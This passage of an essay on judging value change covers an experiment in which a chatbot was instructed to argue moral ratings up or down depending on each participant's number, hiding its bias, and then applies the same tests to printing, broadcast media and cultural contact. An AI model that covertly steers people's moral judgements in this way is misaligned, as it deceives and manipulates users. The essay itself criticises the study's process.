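We know enough about the chatbot's instructions to judge the process. It was instructed to raise real considerations, such as foreseeable harm to argue for a stricter rating, or the pressure on the wrongdoer to argue for a more lenient one. But it chose which considerations to emphasise based on the participant's number, not on what the manager deserved, and it would have argued the other way if the number had been different. Ammann's criterion counts against this process, because people can't easily correct for a bias that someone is hiding from them. The other criteria help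 less, because the chatbot wasn't justifying anyone's power or limiting anyone's options. Anderson might object that nobody spoke for the wife in a scenario about a man who loudly insults his wife's cooking.

Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the manipulation, because participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person. A half-point change in how someone rates a few scenarios is also much less than a change in what a population considers right. Punishment ratings, which the chatbot was not instructed to change, moved far less consistently.

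### Why a lasting change may still be unsound

Badly founded values can last a lifetime, so durability is not a reliable sign of quality. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in 2015 that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still more antisemitic, half a century after the regime fell, than those born earlier or later. Kumar and Campbell could still be right to expect changes based on good reasons to outlast those that come from fashion or admiration.

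A person may keep a value because the reasons for it survive criticism, or because she now judges the criticism by that same value. A lack of regret has the same two explanations. She can regret a change only if she still has enough of her old outlook to object to it, so the more completely a process replaces her values, the less she will regret the change. This is the standpoint problem within a single life. Regret is therefore some evidence that a change went wrong, but a lack of regret is much weaker evidence that it went well.

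Researchers could run a better check based on Williams's question about what people would think if they knew how they had come by a belief. They could show participants the chatbot's instructions, explain that it would have argued the opposite if they had started from a different number, and ask for another rating. Anyone who kept their changed rating could then say which consideration had moved them, and whether it still seemed important beside those the chatbot had played down. This check wouldn't be conclusive, because people sometimes cling to a belief after learning that its source was bad, but it would be more informative than waiting another two weeks.

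### Good values from bad processes

Critics of this approach point out that a value can be right even if people acquired it in a terrible way. East Germany's government censored the press and taught that mothers should have jobs, partly because it needed the workers. In surveys after reunification, people in the east were more likely than those in the west to approve of working mothers, and many readers will think the easterners were right. The chatbot in Hong Kong may also have improved some ratings, because it pushed people away from the extremes and the researchers had chosen scenarios that an earlier group had rated close to the middle of the scale on average.

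The objection is correct, and Kokotajlo's distinction already allows for it. We learn from the process how much weight to give to people's acceptance of a value, but not directly whether the value is good.

Suppose we think a proposed value is as likely to be sound as unsound, and then a society adopts it. If societies like this one adopt 80% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones, the adoption raises the odds that the proposal is sound from even to 4 to 1. If they adopt 80% of both, because a skilled propagandist can win support for either kind, the odds stay even. If a ruler promotes whatever suits him at his subjects' expense, so that these societies adopt 20% of sound proposals and 60% of unsound ones, the adoption lowers the odds to 1 to 3.

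A bad process is evidence against a value only if the process favours bad values over good ones. Otherwise, it only means that we can't count people's acceptance of the value as evidence for it. We can discount what East Germans said about working mothers and still ask how the mothers and their children fared, or whether women of an earlier generation had wanted paid work.

### The history of trust in open argument

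A harder objection is that this way of judging changes is itself a product of past changes. Trust in open argument and the ideal of free inquiry probably owe much to printing, so we can't simply use them to judge printing.

Some standards for a fair process are much older than the printing press. In the Book of Proverbs, the first man to plead his case seems right until someone else questions him. Muslim judges learned from a saying attributed to Muhammad that they should not decide a case before hearing the other side, and Ottoman courts followed such rules long before the empire's Muslims had presses. People who lose a lawsuit also want a hearing. So the demand to hear both sides does well on the checks for an independent standard, as does the objection to judges who take bribes.

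These are rules for settling disputes, though, and don't amount to a belief that everyone should debate religion or marriage in public. The belief that people should find their values for themselves depends even more on recent history. Sharma and colleagues write that values are personal and that each person must discover them. They add that deferring to someone else is not always harmful, but they place a user closer to the severe end of their scale if she says the assistant is morally wiser than she is. A Catholic in 1450 might have thought it humble to say the same to her confessor, and foolishly proud to rely on her own judgement.

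She and a modern reader would probably disagree about how much a person should defer to a moral adviser. But suppose she asks her confessor whether she must obey a cruel husband, and the husband has secretly paid him to say yes. She and the reader would then both have a reason to distrust the confessor's answer.

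## The tests applied to printing and broadcasting

In 1450, a woman who distrusted her confessor had few other people to ask. By the 1520s, a woman in many German towns could hear a neighbour read aloud from a short printed pamphlet which claimed that faith alone would save her and that the Church had misled her. To decide whether such pamphlets left people with better values, we can check whether values kept moving in the same direction, judge the change by earlier standards, examine its effects on people's lives, and ask how it came about. We first need to know which values changed and whether printing changed them.

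### Did print change how people inquire?

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that printing made it easier for scholars to find and correct errors. A scribe who copies a table of star positions makes mistakes, the next scribe adds more, and the table gets worse as it spreads. A printer's mistakes are the same in a thousand copies, so readers in different cities can report them and he can correct the next edition. Scholars could also compare many books side by side and see where respected authors contradicted each other. Eisenstein thought that this made modern science possible and helped turn a quarrel about indulgences into a permanent split in the Church. If she was right, printing led people to value checking a claim above deferring to whoever made it.

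Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were much less reliable than this. Pirates reprinted texts carelessly, and printers made corrections during a print run, so two copies of one edition could differ. Readers had to judge a book by what they knew of the people who made and sold it. In London, the booksellers' guild policed its members' rights to texts, and the Royal Society vouched for reports of experiments. Johns argues that people and institutions like these slowly made print trustworthy.

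A misprint in a 1631 Bible illustrates his point. The king's printers in London left out a "not", so the text commanded readers to commit adultery. The press copied the error as accurately as it would have copied the correct text. Readers who knew the commandment spotted the mistake, and the authorities fined the printers.

The history of printing in Asia also supports Johns's view. Chinese printers had used carved woodblocks for centuries before Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, and Korean printers were using metal type by 1377. Private judgement about religion did not rise comparably in either country. The Chinese government printed the classics that candidates had to master for its examinations. Eisenstein's supporters can reply that a few dozen letters of cheap type are a different technology from thousands of characters. But if printing had encouraged free inquiry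 regardless of who controlled it, we would expect more of it there.

### Presses and Protestant cities

The statistical evidence about printing is better on religion than on inquiry. Rubin (2014) estimated in *Printing and Protestants* that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

In a simple comparison of European cities, those with presses were if anything less likely to turn Protestant. Printers tended to settle in large cities and near bishops, where they had customers but the Church was also strong. In an earlier, 2012 version of the article, Rubin first compared cities that were similar in population, location, self-government and several other respects. Among these, cities with a press were 9 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11 points more likely by 1600, but he found no clear difference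 in 1530.

He suspected that some unrecorded difference between the cities, such as how many people could read before the press arrived, was hiding part of the effect. So he used each city's distance from Mainz. Gutenberg's former assistants and partners knew how to cast the type and kept it secret, so printing spread outwards from Mainz, and nearby cities were more likely to have a press by 1500. Rubin assumed that, among otherwise similar cities, distance from Mainz affected religion only by affecting who had a press. In the simplest form of this method,

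effect of a press = (extra share of near cities that turned Protestant) ÷ (extra share of near cities that had a press)

Suppose cities near Mainz were 10 percentage points more likely to turn Protestant than distant ones, and 20 points more likely to have a printing press. Having a press would then have raised a city's chance of turning Protestant by 10 divided by 20, or 50 points. Rubin used a more elaborate version of this calculation and got 52 points for 1530, 44 for 1560 and 29 for 1600.

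These estimates are much larger than those from the direct comparison, and they depend heavily on his assumption. If 4 of the 10 points in the example came from something else about living near Mainz, such as busier trade routes, the estimated effect would fall from 50 points to 30. Rubin allowed for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where the reformers Martin Luther and Huldrych Zwingli preached, and he checked that distance from Mainz didn't predict a city's earlier wealth or whether it had a bishop. But another standard way of calculating the effect gave weaker results, with no clear effect by 1600. Presses probably helped Protestantism spread in its first decades, but how much is uncertain.

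A city's official religion is also an imperfect guide to its people's values. Town councils and princes usually made the decision, and some of them wanted the Church's property. Cities that turned Protestant did not necessarily accept freedom of conscience. In 1553 the authorities in Protestant Geneva burned the theologian Michael Servetus for heresies he had published in print. Rubin's research is therefore evidence about people's allegiance to a church, and much less about the values for which people now praise the press.

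### Printed manuals and witch trials

The India Forum (2025) published an essay with the opposite verdict, that commercial printing brutally suppressed wisdom and freedom for its first three and a half centuries. Its main example is witch-hunting. European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about half of them. The essay cites research on 553 Central European cities as showing that trials rose sharply whenever printers issued new editions of witch-hunting manuals.

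The best-known witch-hunting manual was the *Malleus maleficarum*, which the Dominican friar Heinrich Kramer published in 1487. Most people already believed in harmful magic, but the theory that witches were members of a conspiracy with the devil had circulated among a few theologians. Kramer set out this theory and told town magistrates how to find and convict witches. Printers in nine cities issued 28 editions by 1650.

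The researchers recorded the year of each city's first witch trial, if any, and compared it with the number of editions printed in the previous ten years. They allowed for religious wars, bad harvests, trade links and trials nearby. When the number of recent editions rose from its average of 1.1 to 2.8, the odds that a city would begin holding trials in a given year rose by about 30%. About a quarter of the cities ever held a trial, so the chance of a first trial in an average year was around 1 in 1,000, and this increase in editions would raise it to about 1.3 in 1,000. The researchers call the association modest. Trials nearby and a city's trade links to other well-connected cities mattered much more.

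The number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so anything else that made trials more common in those decades could produce the same pattern. More trials near where the book was printed would be better evidence of its influence, but the researchers found no such relationship. They suggest that books travelled too easily for distance to matter. Individual cases are more convincing. Nuremberg's council consulted the book in 1489, and officials in Trier used it to justify trials in the 1580s. So printed manuals probably contributed to witch-hunting, but the essay's "whenever" is too strong.

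The manuals changed much of what people believed as fact about witches, but they also changed people's values about what they would accept as a fair trial. Kramer and later writers urged judges to allow torture, hearsay and indefinite detention in witchcraft cases, though courts ordinarily forbade all three.

### Praise that the press helped to produce

Luther called printing "God's highest and ultimate gift of grace" because it carried the gospel to so many people. First Things' *The Typographical Reformation* reports that the English Protestant writer John Foxe and many others also thought God had sent the press to help reform the Church.

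If Rubin is right, these men were judging the press by a faith that it had helped to spread. By his estimate, if 30 of a hundred cities without a press were Protestant in 1600, about 59 of a hundred similar cities with one would have been. Preachers in all 59 might thank God for the press, but about half of those cities would have stayed Catholic without it. Their gratitude shows that the press was effective, but it is weak evidence that the press did good, because preachers in Catholic cities would have called the same change a disaster.

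People today are more likely to praise printing for encouraging free inquiry and private conscience, but the same difficulty arises. Free inquiry did poorly on the four checks on a standard, and private conscience does little better. Medieval theologians taught that a person sins by acting against her conscience, but also that she had a duty to let the Church correct it. Printing probably helped turn this narrow principle into the belief that nobody else may decide what a person should think about God. That belief may be correct, but since printing probably helped produce it, we can't use it to show that printing improved people's values.

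### What the tests find for printing

The values that printing most plainly affected have not moved in a steady direction since 1450. Witch-hunting rose for well over a century and then died out. France granted its Protestants limited toleration in 1598 and revoked it in 1685. Respect for free inquiry grew over the long run, but Europeans read books from one another's countries, so those countries hardly count as separate cases. Printing's much longer history in East Asia gives no sign that the technology changes values in the same direction everywhere.

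Printing was good for learned argument, judged by earlier standards. In 1440, before Gutenberg's press, the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that a document giving the popes authority over much of Europe was a forgery, partly because its Latin contained expressions from a later age. The German knight Ulrich von Hutten had Valla's work printed, and Luther read it in 1520. Scholars and churchmen already objected to forged documents, and printing helped them act on that objection more often.

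By other standards of 1450, printing did harm. Nearly everyone then thought that Christians should belong to one Church, and printed pamphlets helped to divide it. The treatment of accused witches also got worse by existing standards, since courts already had rules against the methods in Kramer's manual. Church authorities had obstructed some of his prosecutions, and he wrote the book partly to rebuke them.

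The effects on people's lives are no easier to add up. Wars between Catholics and Protestants killed millions, but princes also fought them over land and power, and nobody knows how many of the wars would have happened without the press. Protestants also wanted every believer to read the Bible, and Protestant cities with printers opened more German-language schools than Catholic cities with printers. This benefit came from the new values themselves, unlike the health benefits of medical books. Even a Catholic mother who didn't want her son to learn heresy might well have wanted him to be able to read a contract.

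The effect of print on people's beliefs depended partly on how many printers a city had. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015) covers more than 190 cities and towns, 55 of which had printing before 1517. Cities with more printing firms just before the Reformation later produced more Protestant works, even compared with cities whose earlier output had been similar. A plausible reason is that a bishop could put pressure on a single printer, but where there were several, one might risk printing Protestant works anyway.

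Competition therefore made it easier for people to hear views that the authorities disliked. But the same trade produced 28 editions of the *Malleus*, because printers made money from arguments that sold, whether they came from reformers or persecutors. Print was more valuable for answering other books. In 1631 the Jesuit Friedrich Spee, who had heard the confessions of condemned women, anonymously published a book arguing that torture would make anyone confess to witchcraft. According to the philosopher Leibniz, one of the people Spee persuaded later ended the trials in the lands he ruled as a prince-bishop. Spee's book came out 144 years after the *Malleus*, so this correction was very slow, and we can't be sure that print usually led to corrections at all.

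We have high confidence that printing did not cause a value collapse, since people in both Catholic and Protestant towns still had values they could live by. We have moderate confidence that it improved learned argument by standards scholars already accepted. It probably also contributed to a lasting change for the worse in how courts treated people accused of witchcraft. Whether it improved Europeans' values overall depends on how much weight we give to inquiry and to religious unity, and printing probably changed those weights. If we set aside the standards that printing may have strengthened, the overall verdict is "mixed", and we have low confidence that the gains outweighed the losses.

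### Cable television in Indian villages

Researchers can study broadcasting more closely, because they can compare people who could receive a station with similar people who couldn't, and sometimes question the same person before and after. Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, did this for cable television in rural India. They used a survey that questioned women in 180 villages in each of three years, from 2001 to 2003. Cable had already reached 91 of these villages, 68 never had it during the survey, and 21 got it between the first year and the last. For each outcome they estimated

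effect of cable = (change in villages that got it) − (change over the same period in the others)

This removes any difference between villages that stays constant, such as religion or distance from a town.

Jensen and Oster found that women became less accepting of wife-beating and less likely to want their next child to be a son. They also gained more independence, and fewer became pregnant. The survey had asked women whether a husband might beat his wife in each of six situations. In Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, a reanalysis of the same data gives the change for each one:

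| Situation | Change in the share of women who accepted a beating, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| She cooks badly | −7.1 |
| She misuses household money | −5.4 |
| She neglects the children | −3.6 |
| She shows disrespect | −2.8 |
| He suspects her of being unfaithful | +1.3 |
| She goes out without telling him | +1.6 |

Only the first three changes are statistically significant. Altogether, the average woman accepted beating in 0.16 fewer situations out of six.

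Iversen and Palmer-Jones reproduced most of the published results, but they raised serious doubts about how much the results show. Jensen and Oster had said the question about money concerned a wife whose parents failed to give the expected money or jewellery, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money or spent it on herself. Without this question, the total change falls to 0.11 situations and is only marginally significant. The share of women who rejected beating in all six situations didn't change. Among women with no education, who made up 54% of the sample, cable had almost no effect on acceptance of beating or on independence. Many of these women did watch television. In villages with cable, 38% of those without a set at home watched at least once a week.

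The study's main weakness is that its results depend on only 21 villages. Iversen and Palmer-Jones simulated similar surveys and found that most would miss effects of the size reported. Small studies that do find an effect tend to overestimate it, because only unusually large estimates are statistically significant. The effects also appeared within a year, even among women without a television at home. These women may have picked up new ideas from neighbours, or the effects may have come from something else that reached the village at about the same time, such as a new road.

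Asking women whether beating is acceptable measures values more directly than most research on broadcasting does. But a woman may have learned from television what educated people like to hear, and told the interviewer that. Some of the other results concern behaviour, such as an increase of 8 percentage points in the share of women with a say in large household purchases. The study gives moderate evidence that some educated women changed their views on beating, but it did not record whether their husbands beat them less.

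### Soap operas in Brazil

Brazil's birth rate fell from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three in 1991. Over the same period the Globo television network spread across the country, and most Brazilians watched its evening soap operas. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, compared women in areas that already received Globo with women in areas that didn't yet. They found that access to Globo reduced a woman's chance of having a baby in a given year by about half a percentage point, or about 5% of the average. The effect was strongest among poorer women.

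The families in the soap operas were much smaller than real ones. In the plots the researchers examined, most of the main female characters under 50 had no children, and most of the rest had one. To show that these stories mattered, and not just television in general, the researchers looked at babies' names. In areas with Globo, the most popular names were much more likely to include those of characters in that year's programmes.

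The main weakness is that Globo didn't choose where to broadcast at random. It may have gone first to places that were modernising in other ways, although La Ferrara and colleagues found no sign that this explained the result. Having fewer children is also a change in behaviour, which may not reflect a change in values. The effect was largest in the middle and later childbearing years, so women seem to have stopped having children sooner rather than started later. Some may have come to see a small family as better, while others may have wanted to stop anyway and been encouraged by seeing that other women did. As with smaller families elsewhere, we can't tell from birth rates which of these happened.

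### Radio in Germany

German radio is especially informative because the same network broadcast against the Nazis and then for them. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with better and worse reception, which depended mostly on geography. Between 1930 and early 1933, political news had an anti-Nazi slant, and the Nazis did worse where more people could listen. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his party took over the radio. Adena and colleagues found that radio was raising the Nazi vote by the election of 5 March. Later it helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

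One weakness is that the Nazis were also arresting and beating their opponents during those five weeks. Violence can explain a rise in the Nazi vote across the whole country, but it can't easily explain why the vote rose more where reception was better, unless the violence was also worse there. The records are also by place, so we can't tell which individuals listened and changed their minds.

Votes, party membership and denunciations are behaviour, which doesn't always reflect values. A clerk might join the party to keep his job, and a tenant might denounce a Jewish landlord to avoid paying rent. The regional pattern is better evidence about values. The broadcasts worked best where anti-Semitism had a long history, and they reduced support for anti-Semitic policies where it had historically been weak. Radio seems mostly to have strengthened existing hatred and made it easier to act on. The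 surveys of Germans who grew up under the Nazis show that the regime also changed people's values for life, but they can't separate the effect of radio from that of schools and youth groups.

### Radio in Rwanda

During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the radio station RTLM urged its listeners to kill the Tutsi minority. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used this difference to estimate the station's influence, comparing how many people from each village were later prosecuted for taking part in the genocide. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10% of the total, to the broadcasts. Much of the effect on militia violence was indirect, because killing in villages with reception led people in neighbouring villages to join in.

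Others think he overstated the station's influence. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed about 200 imprisoned perpetrators, and in a 2007 article he described radio's effect as marginal and conditional. The men mostly said that local leaders and other men had recruited them in person, and many described fear or pressure. Gordon Danning argued in 2018 that signal coverage is a poor measure of how many people heard a station's propaganda. Prosecutions are also an imperfect measure of killing, because fewer witnesses could accuse killers who left no survivors.

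The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If radio accounted for 10% of perpetrators, the other 90% had different reasons, and a man recruited by a neighbour might not know that the neighbour had been listening to the radio. Prisoners also have reasons to say that others forced them. Radio probably had some effect, but the 10% estimate is uncertain.

The genocide lasted about a hundred days, and neither side has shown that radio changed what Rwandans thought was right. A later experiment suggests that radio could have influenced behaviour without doing so. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) had some Rwandan communities listen for a year to a radio soap opera about reconciliation, while others heard one about health. The reconciliation programme changed some of its listeners' behaviour and their sense of what other people considered normal, but had little effect on their personal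 beliefs. RTLM may likewise have persuaded some men that killing was now expected of them without persuading them that it was good.

### Why people call one change progress and the other corruption

People usually describe the Indian result as progress and the German one as corruption. Most of them hold liberal values, which make the classification obvious. If Germany had won the war, someone raised in the victorious state would probably have called the broadcasts of 1933 an awakening. We therefore need to check whether the other tests support the usual verdicts without relying on current liberal beliefs.

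The way the German change came about counts strongly against it. Hitler's government used the radio to win approval for its own power and silenced anyone who might have answered on air. By Williams's principle, that approval could not justify the power that had produced it. The broadcasts also made false claims about Jews that listeners would have had reason to reject by any standard of evidence. The reversal in 1933 is further evidence against the change, because the network pushed opinion one way and then the other, though nothing had changed about whether the Nazis deserved support.

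The Indian process looks better in some respects. Cable channels competed for viewers, and nobody punished a woman for switching off or disagreeing. Watching also let her compare her own life with ways of living she may not have seen before. However, channels chose programmes to attract an audience, and would have shown obedient wives if that had attracted more viewers. So we have no reason to think the process was corrupting, but little reason to think it would tend to produce better values. The same is true in Brazil, with the added problem that one network made nearly all the soap operas.

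The effects of the German change were terrible by standards that people can accept without being liberals. The regime drove its victims from their homes and then murdered millions of them. Everyone in 1928, including people who disliked Jews, wanted to avoid such treatment for themselves and their children. Radio was only one cause, but denunciations led directly to arrests.

The effects in India are less certain because the survey measured women's opinions about wife-beating, not how often it happened. If husbands hit their wives less once wives stopped accepting it, the change was a clear gain by a standard that long predates it, since people don't want to be hurt. But a wife who no longer accepts beating might also argue back and be beaten for it. We would need records of injuries to know which happened.

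Nazi propaganda conflicted with earlier standards, since most Germans had learned commandments against murder and false witness as children. The regime knew this and kept its death camps secret. But some Germans already held Jews in contempt, and the broadcasts worked best on them. Judged by that contempt alone, the change in their values was not a decline. The case against it depends on their other commitments and on the false beliefs that let them exclude their Jewish neighbours from those commitments.

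In India, many women had accepted beating in at least some situations before cable arrived, so we can't simply say that the change agreed with what they already believed. But women's complaints were older than cable. In the 1970s and 1980s the anthropologists Gloria Raheja and Ann Gold recorded songs in North Indian villages in which wives reproach their husbands and in-laws, and in 1983 Parliament made cruelty by a husband a specific crime. A woman who stopped accepting beating for a badly cooked meal may have been giving more weight to a complaint that her mother had sung about. But the change was a loss by the standard that many husbands and mothers-in-law already held.

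The verdict on Germany therefore doesn't depend on liberal values. People the broadcasts had not yet reached would have had good reasons to condemn the change, and its process and effects also count against it. The verdict on India has weaker support because it rests mainly on women's wish not to be hurt and on the unproven assumption that a change in their opinions reduced the violence.

### A verdict on broadcasting

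Broadcasting cannot be given a single verdict, because its influence depended so much on who controlled it and what they broadcast. It changed behaviour in all four places, though the size of the effect in Rwanda is disputed. The evidence that it changed values is weaker. That evidence is strongest for educated women in India and for Germans already inclined to anti-Semitism.

We can call the German change corruption with high confidence, even though radio was only one part of it. We can call Rwandan radio corrupting with moderate confidence. It helped draw people into murder by spreading lies and threats, but its lasting effect on their values is unknown. The Indian change was probably progress for the women it reached, though our confidence is low to moderate. We don't know whether values changed in Brazil, so we withhold judgement.

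The direction of change over time adds little evidence. In India's national health surveys, the share of women who thought wife-beating was justified for at least one reason fell from 54% in 2005–06 to 45% in 2019–21, while television reached most homes. That fits the cable study, but schooling and incomes also rose, and 15 years is a short time for judging a trend.

The German case also counts against the claim that people have always absorbed new media without lasting damage. German values largely recovered, but only after foreign armies had destroyed the government that controlled the radio, so we can't credit the recovery to people's ability to cope with broadcasting.

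| Test | Printing in Europe | Cable television in India | Soap operas in Brazil | Radio in Germany | Radio in Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did values change? | Probably, though the best evidence is about cities' religion | Some educated women's stated views did | Unknown; birth rates fell | Yes, mainly where hatred was already common | Unknown; behaviour changed |
| Lasting direction | Not clear | Weak sign of one | Smaller families; values unknown | None; the effect reversed when control changed | Too brief to tell |
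| Earlier standards | Gain for learned argument, loss for religious unity and fair trials | Gain by wives' old complaints, loss by many husbands' standards | Gain for women who already wanted fewer children | Loss by most standards, but not by those of existing anti-Semites | Loss by ordinary rules against murder |
| Effects | More schools, but also persecution and a share in religious wars | Good if beatings fell, which nobody measured | Probably good for mothers | Disastrous | Disastrous |
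| Process | Allowed replies, but also spread errors | Free to watch or ignore, but no tendency towards better values | One dominant network, no known attempt to persuade | State monopoly that silenced replies | Incitement backed by threats |
| Verdict | Mixed | Probably progress | None | Corruption | Corrupting influence |
| Confidence | Low on the overall balance | Low to moderate | – | High | Moderate |

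## The tests applied to contact between cultures

Contact between cultures is the hardest case for anyone who claims that past changes in values did no harm. Some peoples who met European settlers said they had lost their values and had nothing to go back to, whereas Germans after 1945 could go back to values that many of them had held before Hitler. The evidence on contact is also some of the poorest, because we mostly hear from the peoples who survived it.

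### Steel axes in northern Australia

The best-known academic account of such a loss is *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians*, which the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp first published in 1952. Between 1933 and 1935 he had spent 29 months with the Yir Yoront and their neighbours, Aboriginal hunter-gatherers on the west coast of Cape York Peninsula. *Of acts and axes*, by another anthropologist, John Taylor (1984), sets out Sharp's argument in roughly these steps.

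1. Men made and owned the stone axes, and older men controlled them. The stone came from quarries about 650 km to the south. Trading partners passed it north in exchange for spears tipped with stingray barbs. They met at large ceremonies, and the chance to trade helped to draw people there.
2. Women, children and younger men also needed axes, but they had to borrow them from older male relatives. Each loan reminded both sides who owed deference to whom.
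3. A myth tied the stone axe to one clan, the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan. Myths gave each clan its totems, which could be animals, objects or events, and connected the clan to its land.
4. Missionaries began to hand out steel axes as wages, as presents and at festivals, to women and even children as well as men. Older men distrusted the missionaries and often went without.
5. Older men now had to borrow axes from women and younger relatives. Trading partnerships broke down, and men had less reason to attend the ceremonies.
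6. No myth explained the steel axe. It might belong to the Iguana clan, which owned the stone one, or to the Ghost clan, to which people had already assigned Europeans. Every other new object raised the same question, and Sharp thought the myth-makers would not be able to keep up.

Sharp concluded that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". He expected people to give up their totemic beliefs entirely and fall into anxiety or apathy. He thought a sympathetic missionary might then help them build a new outlook. If Sharp was right, their values were collapsing.

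Even on Sharp's account, not everyone lost by the change, because steel axes gave women and young men a new sense of freedom. An old man who had to ask his niece for an axe would have seen this as decline, but she may well have been pleased.

### What happened after Sharp left

In 1968 John Taylor went to Edward River, a mission that Anglicans had founded in 1938 in the area Sharp had studied, to find out what had happened. He was still doing fieldwork there in 1988. The mission had baptised about 270 people by 1967, and on paper they were devout Christians. But Taylor reports in *Goods and Gods* that adults and children could still recite their main totems, and that he could match the sacred sites they showed him to Sharp's maps. Men still owned the axes, and women had to borrow them.

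People had also added the newcomers to their myths. In one myth, two brothers set fire to a crowded hut. As it was told by Taylor's time, the people who got out first, unburnt, became white, and those whom the fire charred became the ancestors of various other peoples. Taylor thinks somebody added this part to an older story. People also identified the Christian God with Poonchr, a figure in their own myths who lived in the sky. When Taylor asked which myth accounted for feral pigs, an informant told him confidently that there must be one somewhere, and that it probably belonged to a white man.

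They also invented new rituals. Custom required a family to abandon the place where someone had died, which was easy with a thatched hut. After the government built permanent houses, people developed a ceremony of wailing, feasting and dancing that made a dead person's house fit to live in again.

Taylor traces Sharp's mistake to a list of more than 220 totems belonging to a single clan of about 40 people. If every clan had such a list, the system would cover nearly everything in the world and have no room for anything new, but Taylor found no such lists. He thinks totems are labels for events in myths, and that clans used those myths to justify their claims to land, so a clan's claim to a lagoon doesn't depend on anyone having a myth about steel.

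His findings are a limited test of the prediction. Most of the remaining Yir Yoront had moved to another settlement 65 km away, so he mainly studied their neighbours, though Sharp's argument also applied to those neighbours. He also wrote more about beliefs and rituals than about values, but he found that duties to relatives still governed much of how people treated one another.

The last initiation ceremony took place in 1946, and people stopped performing rites to increase their food supply once they could buy food at a store. By 1988 Taylor was describing widespread alcohol abuse, fights that quite often ended in homicide, rape, and neglect of children and old people. He says that tradition clearly had no remedy for these problems, and a lay preacher in the settlement hoped that the Church could provide one. People who are disturbed by such behaviour still have values, but these values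 no longer had enough influence on how some of them behaved.

We are moderately confident that the collapse Sharp predicted had not happened by 1988. By earlier standards, the change was a loss for older men and partly a gain for women. It led to a steadier food supply but also to serious violence, and Taylor doesn't try to explain where the violence came from. The process looks better than in most colonial cases because the people asked for the mission. But they had few good alternatives when they asked, since cattle stations bordered their land and stockmen reportedly kidnapped children to work on them. We can learn little from the test of direction here, because neighbouring settlements had the same missionaries and later the same government.

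### Plenty Coups and the loss of a warrior's life

Sharp was an outsider predicting a collapse. For the Crow, who hunted buffalo on the northern plains of the United States, we have an account from one of their own leaders. Near the end of his life, Plenty Coups (1848–1932) told the writer Frank Linderman that his people lost heart when the buffalo disappeared and never recovered, and that "after this nothing happened."

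Much had in fact happened to him since then. He had farmed, travelled to Washington to defend Crow land and become a national figure. In *Radical Hope*, the philosopher Jonathan Lear (2006) asks what he might have meant.

Lear's answer starts from what courage meant to a Crow warrior. A man could show it by touching an armed enemy in battle, or by planting a stick in the ground and refusing to retreat past it. Hunting and war also gave other activities, including raising sons and preparing meals, much of their point. In the 1880s the last herds disappeared, the Crow settled on a reservation and the United States government stopped them fighting neighbouring tribes. A man could still plant a stick in the ground, but doing so was no longer brave, just as nobody can score a goal once everyone has stopped playing football. On this reading, "nothing happened" because nothing people did still counted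 as an event in the kind of life they understood.

Lear offers this as a possible meaning and doesn't claim to know what Plenty Coups was thinking. A plainer reading is that Plenty Coups may have been too sad to go over this part of the story, since he also told Linderman that Linderman knew it as well as he did. But Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand, which is very close to what Lear describes.

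Lear is just as interested in how Plenty Coups responded. As a boy, Plenty Coups had dreamed that the buffalo vanished and that a storm knocked down every tree in a forest except the home of the chickadee, a bird that learns by listening to others. The elders took this to mean that the Crow would keep their land if they learned from what happened to other tribes. Plenty Coups later cooperated with the government and urged young people to get an education. Lear calls his hope "radical" because Plenty Coups hoped for a good life he could not yet describe. The dream and the elders' authority were part of the old way of life, so the Crow drew on their own tradition to get through a crisis of the kind MacIntyre describes.

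Whether this was value collapse depends on whom we ask. Charles Taylor writes in The New York Review of Books that many of the Crow people survive but their culture is gone. Sherman (2009), in *The Fate of a Warrior Culture*, asks what it means to speak of a culture's "annihilation" and notes that Lear tries to reconstruct the events from the Crow's own point of view. From that point of view, a warrior born in 1850 had lost the values by which he knew whether his life was going well. But his grandchildren grew up with Crow clans, the Crow language and, in time, other ambitions.

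The old idea of courage may not have died either. During the Second World War a Crow soldier named Joe Medicine Crow touched an enemy, took his weapon, led a war party and captured horses from German officers. These four deeds traditionally made a man a war chief, and the elders recognised them when he came home. The elders still knew how to apply the standard about sixty years after the Crow had stopped fighting their neighbours.

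We can say with moderate confidence that this was a value collapse for many of the adults who lived through it, by their own standard, but not for the Crow as a people in the long run. The way the change came about counts heavily against it, because hunters had destroyed the herds and the government could withhold food from anyone who resisted. The change brought hunger and disease, but the end of raiding also meant fewer young men died in battle, which a Crow mother of 1850 might have welcomed even if her son did not.

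### Peace in the New Guinea highlands

Other peoples have looked back on some results of contact with relief. From the 1930s, Australian patrols entered the highlands of New Guinea and stopped much of the frequent fighting between neighbouring groups. The anthropologist Sterling Robbins reported that men of the Auyana, a highland people, thought life was better since the government came, because a man could eat without looking over his shoulder and leave his house in the morning to urinate without fear of being shot.

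This is good evidence because the men had known both conditions and used a standard that no missionary had to teach them. It is better evidence than Papua New Guinea's constitution, adopted at independence in 1975, which includes a promise to pass on "our noble traditions and the Christian principles that are ours now". Australia no longer governed the country, so nobody was forcing its leaders to write this. But many of them had attended mission schools, and we would expect people to approve of Christian principles once they have become Christians.

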